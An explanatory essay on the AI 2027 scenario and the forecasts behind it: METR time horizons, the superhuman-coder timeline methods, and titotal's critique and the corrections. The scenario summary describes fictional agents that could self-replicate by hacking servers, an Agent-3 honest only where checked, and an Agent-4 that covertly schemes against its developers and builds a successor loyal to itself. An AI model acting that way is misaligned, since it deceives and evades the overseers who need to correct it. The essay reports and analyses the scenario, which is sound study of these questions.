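# AI 2027 and the argument that AI agents' incompetence is temporary

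## What AI 2027 says about unreliable agents

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario that describes, with dates, how artificial intelligence might develop. It opens with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer with little supervision, that are not yet good at their work. A little over two years later in the story, their successors do almost all the research at the leading AI company, and in one of the two endings a later system wipes out humanity. People who watch an agent bungle a simple online order may well conclude that such systems are too incompetent to be dangerous, and the scenario bears on whether that conclusion would still hold for agents two years later.

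### The authors and their method

Kokotajlo had published a similar story, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it year by year, starting with a plausible 2022, then asking what 2023 would look like if that happened, and so on. Incompetence is temporary in that story too. In its 2024, the AIs get "distracted" and lapse into gibberish, and for most tasks nobody can get them to perform acceptably every time. By 2026, AI assistants work well enough for serious economic use, mostly because the models have become bigger and more advanced.

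Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the 2027 scenario to make it more readable, judged in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's older post had got nearly everything right. Alexander was on the team by then, so he was not a neutral judge, but he did list three errors. Two were events that happened earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy about three years early. The third was a rise in AI propaganda that never came.

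OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to write the sequel. The team again worked forward one period at a time, then scrapped the result and started over. They ran roughly 25 to 30 war games, with players taking the parts of governments, companies and AIs, and collected comments from more than a hundred people. They said their goal was to predict accurately, and they did not mean the story as a recommendation.

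Lifland said in a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that many people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked out what one would look like. A concrete story gives readers something definite to disagree with, but each added detail makes the whole story less probable. Kokotajlo called the scenario just one of many possible futures in Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), an interview with the law and security outlet Lawfare. Its readers from well outside the field included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which also reported the group's newer proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until 2040.

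### Time horizon and progress multiplier

Much of the case relies on a measurement from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks, then gave AI agents the same tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human rather than how long the AI works. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it had even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long. The 50% time horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, was two seconds.

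To find the horizon, the METR team fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. Requiring 80% success shortens the horizon by a factor of four to six. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less. This helps explain how an agent can do well in a demonstration and then fail in everyday use.

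The other quantity is the progress multiplier, or how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. In *AI 2027*'s example, a company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in one week as it would otherwise make in 1.5 weeks. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of AI progress, the other half being more computing power. It also includes the time that experiments take to run, so faster typing alone cannot raise it very high.

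### From stumbling agents to a superhuman coder

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with a chapter titled "Stumbling Agents". Companies advertise personal assistants that will order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The assistants look impressive in hand-picked examples but are unreliable in use, and people trade stories of hilariously botched jobs. The better ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the agents of this stage to score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, compared with 38% for OpenAI's existing Operator agent and about 70% for a typical skilled non-expert. Away from public attention, the scenario's coding agents already make substantial changes to software on their own and sometimes save their users days.

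The story then follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds Agent-1, a model whose strongest skill is AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 1.5. It knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely fast, but it is bad at simple long-horizon tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Managers can usually divide a day's work into pieces short enough for it to handle. In the story, an agent can therefore help build its successor long before anyone would trust it with a week-long project.

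In AI 2027, OpenBrain tries to fix its agents' unreliability through training. It pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks, and it trains the next model, Agent-2, almost continuously on games, coding problems and research problems. By January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste, the skill of choosing what to study and which experiments to run, matches only the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to survive and replicate on its own by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, but Chinese spies steal it the next month.

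Agent-3 arrives in March 2027, after thousands of Agent-2 copies have helped with two advances. One lets a model reason and remember in strings of numbers instead of text. The other is a training loop in which a model uses a lot of computing to find good answers, and a successor learns to reach the same answers with much less. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, meaning it can do any coding task that OpenBrain's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

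AI 2027 assumes that all that labour raises the rate of algorithmic progress only fourfold. Lifland explained to Frazier and colleagues that researchers choose an experiment, write the code for it, run it and interpret the result, and that a superhuman coder takes over only the coding. The experiments still need computing power, and somebody still has to choose them well. That takes research taste, which is hard to train because feedback comes slowly and there is little data.

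By June the multiplier is 10. By September Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, has raised it to about 50 and is covertly working against OpenBrain. The evidence leaks, and a committee of executives and officials votes 6 to 4 on whether to keep Agent-4 running. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps it running, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a sham peace between their countries, and in mid-2030 the resulting system kills the human population with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and then builds successors with the goals it intended. Lifland told AXRP that the team also tried to write a good ending in which giving AIs the intended goals takes longer than a few months, but could not find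 one that seemed realistic.

### The argument behind the story

The authors do not set out a formal argument about incompetence, but the story implies one with four premises:

1. The length of task that AI agents can complete grows steadily.
2. Companies train their agents for AI research ahead of most other work.
3. More training and better methods can close the gaps that remain between test tasks and real research.
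4. Automating part of AI research speeds up the rest of AI progress.

If these hold, the weakness of present agents gives little assurance about their successors.

The evidence for steady growth is fairly good. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. They also found that repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model, but only 2 of 32 by the later o1, though these samples are small. Giving up too early rose from 8 cases to 16, but o1 was failing at harder tasks. Agents did worse on "messy" work, where feedback is unclear or they must look for information, but they improved on it at a similar rate. If the trend continued unchanged, agents would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so the AI 2027 scenario also needs the doublings to speed up.

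The claim about training priorities is hardly a forecast, since the companies were already concentrating on coding, as Lifland pointed out in 2025. Coding is a sensible priority because code is easy to check automatically and each company owns large codebases to train on. As a result, outsiders judge agents by shopping errands while the strongest skills are in use inside the laboratories. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the public's understanding of agents to fall further and further behind.

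The argument's claims about the gaps have the least support. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's thinking in 2024 was roughly that AIs were already very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, which means keeping a many-step job on course, noticing mistakes, and switching approach when one fails. On this view, agents stumbled because companies had barely scaled up training on these skills, and a few more orders of magnitude might be enough.

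*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, AI agents would need to gain the abilities they lacked. Lifland's median was 3 months to go from small codebases to very large ones, and 6 months to go from clear instructions with ready-made tests to a vague description with no tests. Professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch gave 11 and 18 months for the same two steps. All the forecasters thought agents could overcome these limitations. But Lifland's 80% range for working without ready-made feedback ran from under a month to 45 months, and according to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

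The feedback from automating AI research mainly affects how soon the trouble comes. Lifland expects a loop in which better AI speeds up research and so produces better AI, with diminishing returns working against it as the easier discoveries run out. Without this loop, agents would still improve, but more slowly, as long as their horizons keep growing and the gaps keep closing. So the conclusion that their present weakness is temporary can hold even if the date of 2027 is badly wrong. A gap that no amount of further training closes would damage that conclusion much more than a wrong date would.

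### What an agent can do and what it would "want"

Whether an agent is dangerous by its own doing depends on its goals as well as its competence. When OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and replicate, *AI 2027* notes that the tests show a capability, not whether the model would "want" to use it. The scenario maintains this distinction between capability and goals throughout. It tentatively describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned, meaning that it has largely taken on the goals its developers intended. Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile, and it is honest only where its training could check. Agent-4 knows that its aims differ from the company's and schemes to protect its own aims.

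AI 2027 attributes agents' dishonesty to a training process that rewards success at hard tasks and can detect dishonesty only in a narrow, checkable area. Outside that area, an honest model and one that merely looks honest earn the same score. This part of the scenario is far more speculative than the growth in ability. AI 2027 says there is no consensus in the literature on what goals such systems would develop. Lifland, one of its authors, estimated from memory that the particular goals in the story were perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

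Incompetence offers some protection while it lasts, because it makes bad behaviour easy to see. In Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, the AIs of 2024 sometimes pursue the wrong goal, but so clumsily that people notice and correct them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3's developers have lost that advantage. They catch it in fewer lies as its honesty training proceeds, but they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Other dangers in the story do not depend on the AI's motives. Agent-1 could give substantial help to terrorists designing a biological weapon, and Agent-2's hacking skill makes it worth stealing.

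AI 2027 treats its forecast as well grounded through 2026, while agents still stumble, and as much closer to guesswork after that, when they stop stumbling. The forecast through 2026 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AIs' own contribution to research starts to change those trends, which AI 2027 says makes the result inherently much less predictable. In the story, it takes a year to get from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at everything, but AI 2027 says this could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. Even the year in the title was only the single most likely one at publication, and the median estimates were somewhat later.

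## How the April 2025 model dated the superhuman coder

The scenario's date comes from a quantitative forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside it in April 2025 with three professional forecasters from FutureSearch. They estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder (SC) running internally. The forecast is therefore also an estimate of how long agents will remain incompetent, at least in coding.

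A company has a superhuman coder (SC) if 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times faster, on average, than the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers could then run 15,000 agents, each finishing in a day what would take the best engineer 30 days. The tasks cover every specialty in which the company's researchers work. An AI that matched the best engineer at every task, but worked at the same speed and cost as much as a human, would not qualify.

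### The METR measurements

The forecast relies heavily on METR's March 2025 study, for which Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, covered software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and took from one minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven were open-ended research engineering problems from RE-Bench that each take an expert about eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and a task's length was usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.

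Of the 13 models METR tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes for 50% success but only 15 minutes for 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary for general readers, reports that the best models of the time almost always succeeded at tasks that take people under four minutes and failed more than nine times in ten at tasks that take them over about four hours.

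The seven-month doubling time of the 50% horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, and the 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. For models released from 2024 onwards, the doubling time was 3.5 to 4 months, but that figure was based on only six models. Kwa and colleagues suggested that companies had begun to train their models to act as agents. They thought more such training would probably speed up the trend, though its effect might also have been a one-time boost from easy gains.

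A forecast from these data depends much more on the doubling time than on the horizon itself. METR calculated that a tenfold error in the measured horizons would move an arrival date by only about two years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would double the wait.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A program scores every task, few tasks carry a heavy penalty for a single mistake, and none involves working with other agents. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas they put "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. Contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems from METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer an hour, which somebody who knows the code may finish in a few minutes.

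### Method 1: extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two methods estimates how many times the current horizon must double to reach the one an SC needs, and how long that will take. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months, between the long-term and recent trends, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

The forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic, who had also worked on the METR study, estimated 1.5 work-months, while Lifland estimated 10 work-years. Lifland started from about six months because he thought a superhuman coder should manage real projects that take the best engineers that long. He then raised the figure because METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard and because METR had timed people who were new to the code. His 80% range ran from one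 month to 1,200 years. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI Futures Project blog post explaining the method, attributes the upper figure to his doubt that METR's tasks are a good proxy for real work.

Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers, measured the same way as the AIs, had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outdo people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reached 10 years. But Kwa and colleagues considered the human figure artificially low, because their pay scheme encouraged testers to give up early and move on to another task.

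With a required horizon H, a current horizon H₀ and a first doubling time T₀, the arithmetic is:

number of doublings: n = log₂(H / H₀)

exponential growth: months = n × T₀

superexponential growth: months = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The last line applies if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave that case a 45% probability and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Both gave a 10% probability to each doubling taking 10% longer. They assigned the rest to steady exponential growth. A work-year here is 2,000 hours and a work-month is 160 hours.

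| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required 80% horizon | 10 work-years (20,000 hours) | 1.5 work-months (240 hours) |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 | 45 |
| Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 | 29 |
| Months if each doubling takes 10% more time | 168 | 71 |

Counted from March 2025, Lifland's 73 months end in spring 2031 and his 37 months end in spring 2028. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the same 16.3 doublings would take until 2034.

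The shape of the curve matters more than the disagreement about the threshold. Lifland's requirement is 83 times Jurkovic's, which adds 29 months under exponential growth but only 8 under superexponential growth. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, all the doublings together take no more than 45 months, so the curve reaches any horizon by the end of 2028. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal objected strongly to this property.

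Each doubling in the length of tasks AI agents can complete might take less time than the last if agents fail at long tasks because they lack a few general skills. According to the AI Futures Project, people handle a long project by breaking it into stages, keeping track of them and regrouping when one goes wrong, and they use the same few skills whether the project takes a month or a decade. An AI that acquired those skills would need fewer new ones to get from year-long tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks than it had needed to get from one-second tasks to day-long tasks, so its failures on long tasks would end rather suddenly.

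The same post also includes an opposing argument. Models learn from enormous numbers of examples, and long tasks are hard to supply in such numbers. Practising a ten-hour video game a billion times, for example, would take ten billion hours. If every longer horizon needs heavy training on tasks of that length, the doublings should slow down. Lifland and Jurkovic also conceded that AIs had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, which makes the comparison with people doubtful. The measurements available in April 2025 could not settle the matter, because the recent speed-up was consistent with a lasting acceleration, a one-time gain or noise.

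### From months of progress to a date

A superhuman coder must also be fast and cheap, so Lifland and Jurkovic added a median of 4 months, with an 80% range of 0.5 to 30. They kept the figure small because the agents in METR's tests were already about five times faster than people and, on average, five to ten times cheaper. They then subtracted 1.2 months, since METR tests released models and companies may have better unreleased ones.

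AI-assisted research has a much larger effect on the date because it speeds up progress. The table gives months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the simulation converts into calendar time one day at a time. The progress multiplier starts at about 1.1 and rises to 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate, or 5.5 in Jurkovic's, when the SC arrives. According to titotal's reading of the code, the simulation averages this multiplier with 1 at each step to account for the half of AI progress that comes from computing power. Halfway through Lifland's run, algorithms improve about three times as fast as in 2024, and AI as a whole improves about twice as fast.

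With his median inputs, this shortens the 73 months, plus 4 for cost and speed, to about 40 calendar months, which puts the superhuman coder in mid-2028. The superexponential curve puts it in late 2026. With Jurkovic's inputs, the dates are mid-2027 and autumn 2026 respectively.

These sums use only the middle values. The simulation repeatedly draws each input from its whole range, and it produced a median of August 2027 for Lifland, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2033.

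Much of the early date therefore depends on help from agents that are still too unreliable to count as SCs. An error in the model's code overstated that help, and correcting it would have moved the median about nine months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The team's replacement model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), assumes smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated.

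### Method 2: benchmarks and gaps

Lifland placed significantly more weight on Method 2 than on Method 1. Method 2 accounts for each difference between test tasks and real work separately, while Method 1 accounts for them all at once by requiring a very long time horizon.

It starts from the saturation of RE-Bench, meaning a score so high that the test no longer separates the AI from the best people. The tasks include speeding up a piece of graphics-processor code and repairing a language model whose internal word representations someone has scrambled. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, which they took to be about the level of the best human. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI scored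 about 0.6 when it could keep the highest-scoring of several attempts.

A curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling, put saturation in 2026. The simulation used ranges that each forecaster chose by judgement, rather than using that result directly. The range was September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

The forecasters expected agents at that stage to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour jobs, though the agents might sometimes work for hours with little help. They then laid out a series of milestones, each of which kept all the earlier requirements and added one more, and estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress.

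| Gap | What the AI can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects at 80% success and human cost, in files of up to 20,000 lines, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in files of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
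| Parallel projects | The same across several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialization | The same on the actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever else an SC needs | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. The simulated totals tend to be higher because each estimate has a long tail on the slow side. Lifland's 80% range for the time-horizon gap alone is 2 to 144 months. The simulation also assumes that the gaps are correlated, so if one is hard to close, the others probably are too.

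FutureSearch was more optimistic about the time horizon. Its longer total comes from the gap between a well-specified month-long project and the job of an engineer at an AI company. On large codebases, for example, Lifland reasoned from METR's tasks, where the amount of code grows in proportion to task length. FutureSearch thought there were too few data points for that. It added that if companies had to generate artificial training examples that complex, this could be a huge challenge.

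Lifland and Jurkovic had measured trends for the time horizon and falling costs, but estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. The time-horizon row reuses Method 1's doubling times with adjustments, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Work without ready feedback

Lifland and FutureSearch differ most on feedback, by just over 12 months. If agents are good only at tasks where they get feedback on whether they have succeeded, they could remain incompetent elsewhere for a long time, regardless of how their measured horizon changes.

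There were already signs of such dependence. Agents working on RE-Bench can check their score at any time, and they did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. FutureSearch noted that a substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting their initial settings. When Kwa and colleagues read the records of their own tests, they found that models without tests or an answer checker often struggled to tell whether their solution was right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function when every probe counted against it.

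Lifland derived his 6 months from a series of guesses. He supposed that an agent would be set back by 1 to 18 months if it could no longer make several attempts and keep the best. That setback might be 5% to 50% of the distance to work that is very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied it by 2 to 10. He then assumed that an AI able to carry out huge coding projects would already have covered 50% to 90% of that distance, since such projects often provide poor feedback. He had OpenAI's o3-mini model combine the ranges, and it returned 0.8 to 45 months.

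The forecast depends heavily on the last assumption, which amounts to saying that skill acquired with feedback mostly transfers to work without it. That claim is the point in dispute, and Lifland himself gave reasons to doubt it. Progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, but the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. He wrote that AIs might keep improving by trying many things and seeing what works, without gaining the general reasoning that vaguer tasks demand.

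Jurkovic's median was only 3 months, "mostly an intuitive guess", and the indicators Jurkovic cited were higher. AI performance on the messier half of tasks was about 7 months behind the tidier half for tasks longer than an hour, and about 15 months behind for shorter tasks. A separate estimate, based on the value of repeated attempts, was 12 to 24 months, but Jurkovic expected earlier progress to have covered about half of that.

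FutureSearch estimated 18.3 months, with an 80% range of 1.7 to 58, by considering what the work involves. An engineer with a vague assignment needs memory and planning to weigh the wishes of dozens of people, which are seldom spelled out and keep changing, and to understand what the organisation is trying to achieve. If agents had reached the earlier milestones without becoming strong planners, this gap could be the main bottleneck. However, the forecasters thought the gap would be easier to close because the model covers only coding for AI research, which is narrower than work in general.

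FutureSearch explains more convincingly than Lifland what makes the work hard, but its number is no better measured. Neither account shows whether the gap closes at all. The simulation gives every gap a finite number of months, so it can estimate how long the agents' incompetence lasts, but it assumes that the incompetence ends.

### The April 2025 forecasts

To convert Method 2's months into dates, Lifland and Jurkovic again allowed for AI-assisted research and unreleased models. They also assumed that growth in computing power would slow by half from 2029 and growth in the number of human researchers would slow after about 2028. The AI Futures Project reported median dates of October 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for FutureSearch.

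Each forecaster then made an all-things-considered forecast, which accounts for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. The 80% ranges are in brackets.

| SC forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Method 2 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
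| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Every forecaster's final estimate was later than the models' output. Lifland's was about two years later than the result of the method he preferred. All of these dates assume no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption. FutureSearch expected the longest wait, but still gave about a 10% chance that a superhuman coder would exist by 2027, and at least the same chance that none would exist by 2050.

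## Criticism, corrections and longer forecasts in 2025

Lifland first revised the forecast dates on 7 May 2025, within five weeks of publication. In an appendix to his and Jurkovic's forecast, he changed both methods, moving the Method 1 median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the Method 2 median from December 2028 to March 2030. He credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. His co-authors did not necessarily endorse the new version.

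| Change | Effect on Method 1 median (months) | Effect on Method 2 median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth becomes likelier as horizons lengthen | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | +3 | +2 |
| Starting share of software progress raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New assumptions about growth in human researchers | 0 | +4 |
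| New assumptions about growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doubling times shrink | +1 | +1 |

Lifland estimated each effect with a separate set of 5,000 simulations, so the columns do not add up exactly to the total shifts of 18 and 15 months.

The May version models diminishing returns by assuming that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. If a field has put in 100 researcher-years, its next step takes 100 more and the one after that takes 200. Extra labour from AI agents therefore produces less and less progress, so the half-competent agents of the next few years speed up progress less than the April version assumed.

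### A curve that becomes infinite in 45 months

In June, titotal, a computational physicist, published a much longer critique. Its main target was the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had described the curve only in words, so titotal worked out the equation. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before, then n doublings take:

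t = T₀ · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

The horizon after n doublings is H₀ · 2ⁿ, so:

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α is 0.1. As t approaches T₀/α, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. With T₀ at 4.5 months, that happens after 45 months. An AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches 24 hours after 22.5 months, about 5 work-years after 36 months and more than 400 work-years after 40.5 months. Past the 45th month the formula no longer gives meaningful values, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

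The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/α, so the curve becomes infinite on the same date whatever its value. A Reddit user tested this by setting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That adds 36 doublings, which would take over 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve, they add only 8 months to Lifland's case. With the 15-nanosecond start, the full simulation still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder, and its most common result was mid-2026.

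The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that this exposed a fault, but thought it mattered little because the forecast always started from a 15-minute horizon. The AI Futures Project replied in late 2025 that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

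That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't support the value of α. The April simulation fixed α at 10% in every run, and titotal called it one of the most influential numbers in the model. Before counting any help from AI, Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 51 months with an α of 5%, 37 months with 10% and 28 months with 15%. When the May revision let α vary, the median moved by only a month, because faster and slower runs largely offset each other.

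titotal also disputed the reasons for expecting such a curve. One of them was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training. But if the delay is shrinking, release dates make progress look faster than it was, so the point favours slower growth. The AI Futures Project withdrew the argument.

### The coding error and the fit to past data

A model of steady processes should give sensible results when run backwards, but titotal found that this one did not. With Jurkovic's values, it implied a progress multiplier of about 0.6 in 2022, which taken literally means that AI tools were slowing researchers down at the time. Jurkovic had estimated that they had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

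The cause was a mistake in the code. Lifland had meant the gain from AI, the multiplier minus one, to grow by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. The code instead applied that growth to the whole multiplier. In the authors' example the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 at the superhuman coder, and halfway there it should be the geometric mean of the two gains, plus one:

intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

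in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The simulation gave agents halfway to a superhuman coder more than twice the gain that Lifland intended. Correcting this error alone moves the median about nine months later. It also keeps the multiplier above 1 for past dates.

With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fits past time horizons much better and the exponential one fits them worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that the good fit was largely luck, because nobody had run the check before publication. The check also doesn't distinguish the two curves very well. METR's 50% horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about six years. If AI assistance is left out, the superexponential curve would have taken about eight years to cover the same range, and the exponential curve, with steady 4.5-month doublings, would have taken four.

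The AI Futures Project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each for their corrections. Together with a few small fixes by the team, these moved Lifland's Method 1 median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The change was large for a forecast whose headline year was 2027, but it brought the model close to Lifland's all-things-considered median in April, which was 2030.

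### The published graph and its rivals

The graph of rising time horizons in *AI 2027* was a simplified curve, separate from the forecasting model, though many readers took it for the model's output. It was labelled as making each doubling 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%, and it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo later plotted new AI systems on versions of the graph and cited the match as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was much too early to call.

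The AI Futures Project apologised and replaced the graph. It had meanwhile found another bug, which applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of doublings of the horizon. It pointed out in its defence that the published curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical run, so the new results would have looked even better against the real model. That is true, but agreement with a hand-made curve did not test the model. The team also conceded that the results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, and hardly any evidence about whether the doublings were speeding up.

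titotal then showed how little the data could settle. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six, none of which titotal endorsed, gave these dates for the thresholds that Jurkovic (1.5 work-months) and Lifland (10 work-years) had set for an SC:

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
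|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Method 1's superexponential curve, with AI assistance | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited its own blog. It also largely accepted that the RE-Bench stage of Method 2 served no purpose, and dropped that stage from its next model. It disagreed with titotal's view that the score ceiling should come from the data alone. Fitting the ceiling that way gives about 0.5, but METR's reference solutions already score 1.0.

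The two sides still disagreed most about what such a model is useful for. titotal wanted it to have strong theoretical support or a tested fit to data before anyone based life decisions on it, and advised making plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that some decisions have to be made before a model can meet that standard. He argued that someone deciding whether to start law school is betting on AI timelines even if they ignore them. He agreed that plans should be robust, but wanted them to account for the possibility that AI arrives soon.

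### Why the authors kept the superexponential curve

After all this, the AI Futures Project decided that it should have given superexponential growth more than Lifland's 45%, for two reasons.

The first comes from the definition of a time horizon. An AI that can do every task human experts can do, however long, with at least 80% success has an infinite 80% horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

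Lifland tested the idea by imagining human coders sped up 100 times. If one attempt at a very long project succeeds only 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. This helps only if the coder can tell which attempt worked. That condition matters because agents struggled without ready-made tests.

A physicist objected in the comments on the AI Futures Project's next model that any AI is a finite system. An engineer who codes for a quarter of a 40-year career has a horizon of 10 years at most, so an AI could be superhuman with a horizon not much longer than that. Chess programs went far beyond human players without a sudden leap to infinity. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which performance rises with time spent:

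human: h₀ + h·t

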